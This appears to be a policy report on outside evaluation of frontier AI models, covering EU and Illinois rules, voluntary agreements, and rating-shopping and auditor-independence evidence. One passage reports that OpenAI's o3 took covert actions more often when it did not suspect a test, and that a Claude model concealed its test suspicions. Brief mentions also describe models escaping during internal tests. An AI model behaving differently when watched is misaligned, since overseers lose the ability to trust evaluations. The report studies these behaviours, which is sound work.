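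Customers have not obviously punished Chinese developers either. In November 2026, more than a year after the DeepSeek evaluation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. These businesses had a selfish reason to care about the evaluation's hijacking results, but they may not have known about them, or may have thought the saving was worth the risk.

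The Index has a mixed record. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety policy, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more companies now answer it than at first. But xAI stopped answering, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, despite their mediocre grades.

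### What an uninvited evaluator can't reach

An evaluator with a customer account cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, so it could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It also would not have seen how OpenAI monitored the models, which is the kind of thing embedded assessments are meant to examine.

Testing also starts after release. A developer that hosts its own model can still add a safeguard overnight, just as Volvo's rivals could improve their next cars, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Moonshot sells access to a model before releasing its weights, which gave outsiders 11 days to test Kimi K3. A longer gap would cost Moonshot little, because it could keep charging for access, and it would give evaluators time to find something that might persuade the company to delay releasing the weights.

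Terms of service are another obstacle to testing closed models. Leading developers generally forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, which a safety test may need to do. An evaluator that breaks the rules could lose its account and possibly be sued. Car makers have no comparable power to take back a car that the buyer plans to crash-test.

### A safe harbour and a common form

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and responsibly disclosing what they find. A university or another trusted body could vet applicants to keep criminals from posing as researchers, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

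Vetting would also help developers distinguish evaluators from rivals trying to copy their models. The House committee found that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, and a rival that sends a model thousands of questions to copy it can look much like an evaluator. This gives developers a legitimate reason to block suspicious accounts, but they can also use it as an excuse to block critics. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

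A researcher who finds a flaw also has to report it to someone who can fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which to use. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Recipients do not normally pass reports on, so someone who discovers a trick that works on models from five developers may have to fill in five different forms.

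FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that adapts its questions to the type of flaw and can send the report to several developers, security bodies and incident databases at once. The team developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and consulted 49 experts. The form should save researchers time and help a warning about one model reach the developers of other models with the same weakness, though it can't make any developer act on the warning.

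## How law and the threat of law change the choice

An evaluator with a customer account can't access the models a developer keeps for internal use, but a government can order the developer to let someone examine them. The prospect of a law can also influence a developer, which may give evaluators access in the hope of avoiding regulation. A government that lacks the power to order access can still ask for it and record what the developer agrees to in a voluntary agreement. In 2026 all three pressures acted on the same few companies, so their effects are hard to separate.

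### The EU's clause on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act doesn't require outsiders to do any of this work, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act.

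Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the signatories' own evaluations. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, good security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. The developer has to give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test questions without permission. This restriction makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

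A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either predate the code or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would make it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship rarely could, because developers usually release flagships for their higher scores.

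The other exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to delay the launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that a shortage of qualified assessors could limit what the clause achieves. A developer could also cause the shortage itself by offering evaluators too little time. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time.

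The first draft was simpler. It called for enough independent expert testing before deployment and named the AI Office, the Commission body that now enforces these rules, as one possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

### Which developers signed

Signing the EU code of practice has practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

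The table combines the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the public record of outside evaluation.

| Developer | Safety chapter of the code | Outside evaluation on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Signed | Named independent evaluators |
| Amazon | Signed | A pilot with METR, few details |
| Microsoft | Signed | None for its own models |
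| xAI | Signed this chapter only | Unnamed testers, by its own account |
| Meta | Refused | METR in 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not signed | None with the developer's involvement |
| Z.ai | Not signed | A Chinese state-linked body, by its own account |

Mistral, Cohere and IBM also signed. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that xAI said it supports AI safety when it announced that it would sign part of the code. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

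Whether a developer signed the code is a poor guide to whether it uses outside evaluators. Microsoft signed but has no outside evaluation on record, perhaps because it thinks its models fall under an exception or below the threshold for systemic risk. Meta refused to sign but later let METR carry out an evaluation. The Act may help to explain why Meta changed its practice after Llama 4. Because it had not signed the code, Meta had to prove its compliance another way, and a METR report could serve as evidence. But there is no public sign that Meta had this in mind.

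### Enforcement since August 2026

For the code's first year, nobody could punish a developer for ignoring it. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She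 didn't name the companies. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine it.

The Commission has published neither the answers nor any finding on the evaluator clause. There is little public evidence on how much time evaluators get. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, half the code's figure of 20. This doesn't prove a breach, because the code gives the figure as an example and METR's assessment was narrow, but it suggests that the new powers had not yet given evaluators more time.

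The Commission has pressed harder on the summer's break-ins. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, and it could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during internal tests. The Hugging Face attack started with unreleased models in use inside a developer. If the exemption applies, European law could make a developer have its finished product tested but couldn't make it let anyone examine such models.

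The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asking the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and pay that could attract people from the leading developers.

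### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement in SB 315 applies to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, such a company must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

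The law protects the auditor's independence fairly well. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

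But the audit covers compliance with the law, and the law mostly requires a developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the developer doesn't have to promise that any third party will test a model.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Alder, the developer that gave its evaluator five days with the public version, writes in its framework that it uses outside testers "where appropriate", and then decides that no model needs them. An auditor could find Alder fully compliant. Suppose Birch promises every evaluator 25 business days and once gives only 15. The auditor would probably have to report a deviation, and the state could seek a fine. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and may recommend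 improvements, so a vague framework could still draw some criticism.

### What California and New York leave out

Illinois modeled most of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

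SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer may lawfully answer "none", but customers and officials no longer have to guess why it hasn't mentioned an evaluator.

| | EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must do | Test the model | Audit compliance with the law | Nothing |
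| Ways around it | A similarly safe model, or a failed search | An equivalent federal audit | None needed |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | January 2028 for the audit | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York |
| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million in California; the same as Illinois in New York |

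For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. The largest Illinois fine for a first violation would equal about ten minutes of revenue. A large developer is therefore more likely to obey the Illinois law to avoid embarrassment, or because it wants to comply, than to save money.

The three states may still set a national standard. Their lawmakers estimate that the states together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer would find it awkward to run separate safety programmes for Illinois and Texas. Illinois will accept a federal audit in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

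### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Most outside evaluation began before any of these duties applied. Developers may have agreed to it in the hope of preventing them. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies choose how much to regulate themselves, and the public then decides whether a campaign for a law is worth the cost. Companies can prevent the campaign by regulating themselves just enough that it is no longer worthwhile.

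Suppose a law would raise safety from level 0 to level 10. Campaigners value each level at $3 million, and a campaign has an even chance of success. If developers have done nothing, a campaign is worth an average of $15 million to campaigners. Each level costs the developers $2 million, and fighting a campaign costs them $5 million. If they do nothing and face a campaign, they would therefore lose $15 million on average.

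| Cost of a campaign | Safety level that prevents it | Cost of that level to developers | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $12 million | 2 | $4 million | Adopt level 2 |
| $6 million | 6 | $12 million | Adopt level 6 |
| $3 million | 8 | $16 million | Take their chances with a law |

When campaigning for a law is expensive, developers can ignore the threat of one. As campaigning gets cheaper, they regulate themselves more, though never as much as the law would require. Once campaigning is very cheap, preventing a political fight through self-regulation costs developers more than the fight itself, so they stop trying to prevent it.

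Both sides can gain from this bargain. If a campaign costs $12 million, campaigners would expect a net gain of $3 million from campaigning against developers that had done nothing, but level 2 gives them $6 million without a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also found some support in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases more where conservation groups had more members and a political campaign was therefore more likely.

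The bargain benefits the public only if people can see what level of evaluation they are getting and the companies can't easily lower it later. A factory that installs a filter will usually keep it, but an AI developer can announce level 6, deliver level 2, and end the programme once legislators have turned to other issues.

### Whether developers were trying to prevent a law in 2026

The timing fits the model fairly well. President Trump opposed new rules, so a campaign for a federal law looked difficult at the start of the year. The summer's break-ins made it easier by alarming the public and bringing the companies before Congress. Developers then promised much more than they had in the spring, including embedded evaluators and the outside auditors in the White House accord. OpenAI's narrow pilots also look like an attempt to do just enough to head off legislation.

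The model fits companies that ask for a law less well. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill while trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Amodei's later call for compulsory embedded evaluators doesn't fit the model either, unless Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals.

A developer can also try to replace a strict law with a milder one. Congress had several stricter proposals before it, including a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day.

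In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

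The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic wanted to shape the law as well as comply with it. If the draft had removed the Illinois audit without adding an equally strict federal one, developers would have faced less outside scrutiny. But Anthropic may have been writing for a president who disliked regulation, and a modest bill could do more than a strict one that failed to pass.

The threat of legislation has since grown. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, as Uuk notes. If Maxwell and colleagues are right, developers can be expected to offer more voluntarily in early 2027, unless they decide that a law will pass whatever they offer.

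### When companies keep voluntary promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies keep such promises. They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these sites had committed to look for their own violations, report them to the government and correct them.

Sites were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible, because a regulator can inspect often without threatening anyone in particular. A company that volunteers without being threatened may believe in the practice, and inspections then give it a reason to keep going, whereas one that volunteers under threat may only want the threat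 to go away. Sites with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were less likely to follow through.

By this standard, conditions were fairly favorable for the promises of September 2026. The AI Office had begun asking developers about evaluators' access less than three weeks earlier, and nobody had threatened to punish a company that refused embedded evaluators. Anthropic kept its promise, but by early December OpenAI had not given its assessors the access Altman had promised. Since both companies faced the same regulators, the legal environment can't explain the difference between them.

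Short and Toffel's results are less encouraging about Google, Meta and xAI. These companies must find an outside auditor by a White House deadline of 31 December, and hardly anyone will check what the auditor sees. AI developers are also harder to check than factories, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions but regulators have no comparable way to measure whether an evaluator had enough access.

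### Agreements with government institutes

The British and American institutes get most of their access to unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024 the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the British government is voluntary and not legally binding.

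Such agreements state an intention to cooperate and leave most details to be settled for each model. In practice, the institutes have often had about a week for testing, sometimes with versions that had weaker safeguards.

In return, developers get government testers who can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a private evaluator can't obtain. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

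If a developer withdraws from testing, the UK institute can do little about it. Anthropic left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1, and the known consequences were a newspaper story and some concern in government. The drafters of the EU code noted that the British institute had no regulation to enforce. The institute could still test the model after release, as any customer could, and the government could buy from another developer, but neither would have delayed the launch.

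An institute that relies on developers' goodwill also has to maintain it. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors may avoid damaging findings because they want access to the next model. A publicly funded government institute doesn't depend on a developer's money, but it still needs access to the developer's models.

The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. That power would also matter to evaluators inside companies. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious concerns go to a government body if the developer and its board don't address them. A body with no legal powers could only ask the developer to reconsider, while the Commission could restrict the model's sale.

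### Whether a law would freeze immature tests

Critics of compulsory evaluation worry that a law would lock in today's tests while models keep changing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives them a good example, an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested. The model sometimes remarks in its reasoning that it may be in a test. When researchers removed these remarks, o3 took covert actions in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

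Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned the suspicion in only 0.8%. If a 2024 law had required evaluators to send a model questions and read its answers, developers could now comply by passing a test that no longer reveals much.

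The existing laws mostly avoid this mistake by not naming particular tests. The EU code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, and its drafters recommended a review about every two years, which is a long time in AI, with emergency updates in rare cases. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. This wording can still apply as the field improves, but until the field agrees on its standards, developers have a lot of room to interpret it.

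Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. If Anthropic's staff started to examine internal states, its outside evaluators could do so too, without any change in the law. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the rule addresses the objection better than a list of approved tests would. However, it would require little access from a developer that does very little testing, so the law would still have to set a minimum for such developers. The code's 20 business days would be a reasonable place to start.

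## Competition among evaluators and the question of who pays

Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but it lets them choose the auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report could therefore lose the next year's contract, and this risk grows as more auditors enter the market. Because their customers are the companies being audited, auditors may compete by offering easier audits.

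### How shopping inflates an honest rating

Rating shopping means choosing among certifiers, or among their results, to get the most favourable verdict. Economists studied it closely after 2007, when many mortgage securities with top credit ratings collapsed. The banks that created these securities had paid for the ratings and could choose which to publish.

In 2009 Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every rating agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased estimate that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The seller collects several estimates and publishes the highest, so published estimates are too high on average.

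If two evaluators score the same AI model for safety with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one point, their scores will differ by 1.13 points on average. The higher score is half that difference above their midpoint, and the midpoint is correct on average, so publishing only the higher score inflates the result by an average of 0.56 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model whose true score is one point below the pass mark passes at least once.

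| Assessments | Average inflation from publishing the best | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |

A developer gains less from shopping among evaluators that tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same flawed benchmark. If the correlation between two evaluators' errors is 0.75, the higher of their scores is only 0.28 points too high on average. A developer gains more from shopping when the errors are larger. For the same reason, Skreta and Veldkamp expected more ratings shopping as securities became more complex. Rating agencies rarely disagree about a simple bond, but they may disagree widely about a bundle of thousands of mortgages. AI evaluations are more like the bundle, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely.

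A reader who knew that a developer had published the best of three scores could subtract 0.85, but usually only the developer knows how many assessments it commissioned.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled rating agencies that may be dishonest. An agency shows the seller of an investment a proposed rating and gets paid only if the seller publishes it. The agency weighs that fee against the damage to its reputation if a highly rated investment fails. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance at a good rating. Over a broad range of conditions in the model, the market works worse with two agencies than with one.

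Bolton and colleagues found that credit rating agencies inflate ratings more when failures are unlikely, when more investors are trusting, and when a client is large or comes back often. Frontier AI meets at least two of these conditions, because catastrophes are rare and a handful of developers release new models every few weeks. An evaluator that lost Anthropic or OpenAI as a client would have few other potential clients.

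### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated American credit ratings, and regulators hoped more competition would make ratings more accurate. The growth of a third agency, Fitch, provided a test. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared the older agencies' ratings across industries and years.

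Where Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the older agencies' ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step, for instance from A- to A. Ratings also predicted default less well. Companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with an investment-grade rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Accounting ratios predicted default just as well as before, so companies had not simply become harder to judge.

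Becker and Milbourn think competition caused this decline by reducing the future profits that a good reputation would bring, which gave agencies less reason to rate accurately. Ratings shopping probably was not the cause, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not suppress a rating it disliked. Competition could therefore make AI evaluators more lenient even if developers never commissioned a second opinion.

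Other evidence is less discouraging. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth, controlling for unobserved differences between industries. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings, so the evidence from corporate bonds remains in dispute. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative after Standard & Poor's began competing with A.M. Best, the established agency.

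Banks could shop for ratings more easily on the mortgage securities that failed than on corporate bonds, because an agency could not rate those securities without the bank's private data. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". An unreleased AI model is similar because nobody can test it without the developer's help. A released model is more like a corporate bond, because METR or a government institute can test it uninvited and the developer can't keep the result from the public.

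### Garages that pass their customers' cars

Vehicle inspections provide much larger samples. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. But they still have a reason to pass cars, because a driver whose car fails can go to another garage, and one whose car passes may return for years of repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test facilities from 2007 to 2010. The average pass rate was 93%. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 after adjustments for the car, the neighbourhood and the year. This means that each extra rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

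Three further results suggest that the garages were competing for customers. Facilities that tested only their owners' fleets, such as those run by universities and utilities, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Extra rivals raised pass rates almost entirely for cars built before 2001, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily. Each extra rival also raised the pass rate about four times as much at garages in their first year of testing as at established ones. New garages had few regular customers, and most garages that closed during the study had been testing for less than two years.

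Reputation did little to restrain the garages, because a driver who wants a pass has no reason to complain about a false one. AI evaluators have more demanding readers, including officials and rival researchers who can look for mistakes. Still, competition did the most damage in tests of older cars, where the tester had room to adjust the outcome. That result applies directly to AI evaluators, who have a lot of room because they choose the tasks, the settings and how to treat odd results.

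### Two labels for timber

Competition between certifiers can also raise standards. Environmental groups and some timber companies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The main American forest industry association soon responded by creating the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), the forestry programme in Lenox and Nash's comparison of industry clubs. The SFI's rules were looser than the FSC's, and at first companies reported on their own compliance.

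Campaigners compared the two programmes publicly and pressed retailers to prefer the stricter one. In 1999 Home Depot promised to favour certified wood. SFI had introduced optional outside audits the year before. It later made audits a condition of certification, added environmental requirements and became independent of the industry association. In a 2010 study, the sociologist Christine Overdevest attributed much of this improvement to the repeated comparisons, which showed buyers SFI's weaknesses.

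The pressure worked in both directions. FSC began to allow its label on products that mixed certified wood with other wood, partly because manufacturers found the original rule impractical. SFI is still the easier programme for many large landowners, and it covers more North American forest than FSC does.

Whether a second, weaker label helps depends on which companies adopt it. Suppose four companies hold a strict label that prevents 10 units of damage at each, or 40 in total. Five companies with no label then adopt an easier one that prevents 3 units at each. The total rises to 55 if the first four keep the strict label, but falls to 34 if three of them switch to the easier one. Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon showed in 2014 that such switching can make two accurate labels protect the environment less than the strict one alone.

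The White House accord defines its outside auditor loosely, which may bring in developers that would never accept embedded evaluators. The loose definition may also let other developers settle for less than embedded evaluation, as OpenAI seemed to do when it cited the accord instead of Altman's pledge.

The garages and the forest certifiers both competed for business, but drivers judged the garages and wanted an easy test, while Home Depot and the campaigners judged the certifiers and wanted a label they could defend. AI evaluators would face the same pressure as the certifiers if large customers or governments publicly compared them and rejected weak evaluations.

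### Auditors that the factory did not choose

The best evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories need a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory hired its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment there. Of the 473 factories in the sample, 233 moved to a new system, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports such research.

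The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory had not hired them.

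Duflo and colleagues found that pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the repeat measurements or the guaranteed fee. The factories also had reason to fear an accurate report, since Gujarat's regulator could punish or close them. An AI developer that received a bad report from a randomly assigned evaluator would usually face no such penalty.

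Repeat measurements are also easier for smoke than for AI. Two honest technicians at the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests carelessness or fraud. Evaluators who disagree about whether a model schemes may both be honest but have written different tests. A second evaluator could still catch invented or selectively reported results by rerunning the first one's tests on the same version of the model, but this would not show whether the tests were any good.

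### Who funds the AI evaluators

AI developers control most evaluations much as factories in Gujarat used to control their audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers decide which evaluators to admit and sometimes pay them. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered assessors direct payment or help with the cost of using its models, and that no payment depended on the results.

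METR is unusual in refusing money from developers. Its donors include foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from the European AI Office. METR also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties.

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Other ties to developers |
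|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and a small EU contract | Free use of models |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | Voluntary access agreements |
| Irregular, a security company | Investors and clients, including developers | Sells security research to developers |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic | Helps OpenAI monitor and debug training |
| Scale AI | Investors, mainly Meta, and clients | Sells training data to developers |
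| Accenture | Consulting clients | Helps businesses adopt models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

Scale AI's case shows how quickly an evaluator can lose its independence. In February 2025 the US government's AI institute named Scale as its first approved outside evaluator. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. In any later assessment of Meta's models, Scale would have been judging its largest shareholder's work.

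Readers of an evaluation don't always learn who paid for it. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch apologised for not being more open. There was no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers, but the secrecy gave people a reason to doubt a result that may have been sound.

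### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in what Kalkar and colleagues call a full-service evaluation practice. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Accenture could hire and train far more evaluators than the nonprofits can, which would help if the lack of qualified people became an excuse for skipping evaluations.

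But Accenture also makes money when businesses use Claude. The two companies formed a dedicated business group in December 2025. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its models and that the companies had agreed to invest jointly in a centre that designs Claude products for particular industries. Accenture therefore seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator inside a company should have no other significant business with it.

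Suppose Accenture earned $20 million a year from evaluating Claude and $500 million from helping clients use it. If a bad finding cut the consulting income by 5%, Accenture would lose $25 million, more than it earned from the evaluations. The people who run Accenture's consulting business would see that risk without anyone at Anthropic having to threaten them.

Financial auditors had the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing enormous debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

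Accenture has some reasons to be strict. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. Working with both gives it less motive to favour one developer over the other. Its clients would also be angry if it recommended an agent that leaked their data, so it has good reason to report failures that hurt customers. It has much less reason to report that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because that finding could reduce sales of every developer's models without protecting any particular client.

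### Whether developers have already shopped

The clearest case of shopping in AI involves capability rather than safety. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site let developers choose which scores to publish. If all 27 versions had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best score about two standard deviations too high. Some versions were presumably better than others, so part of the advantage may have been real. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

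No developer is publicly known to have commissioned two safety evaluations and hidden the worse result. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business, but their example of this going wrong comes from credit-rating agencies.

One reason may be that developers have had few evaluators to choose from. Each evaluator specialises, so a developer that disliked METR's verdict could not easily get the same assessment elsewhere. Evaluators also disagree openly with developers, as METR did over Anthropic's February risk report, and dropping METR after such a dispute would attract attention.

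Shopping for a lenient evaluator would be hard to detect. Developers have used unnamed testers and confidential contracts, and METR's 2026 pilot let companies withdraw without public notice. Anthropic left the UK institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1 while American organisations kept their access. This is consistent with shopping, but there is no evidence that Anthropic expected a harsher verdict from the UK institute. Developers can also shop for favourable terms by choosing an evaluator that asks for less access or accepts tighter limits on publication.

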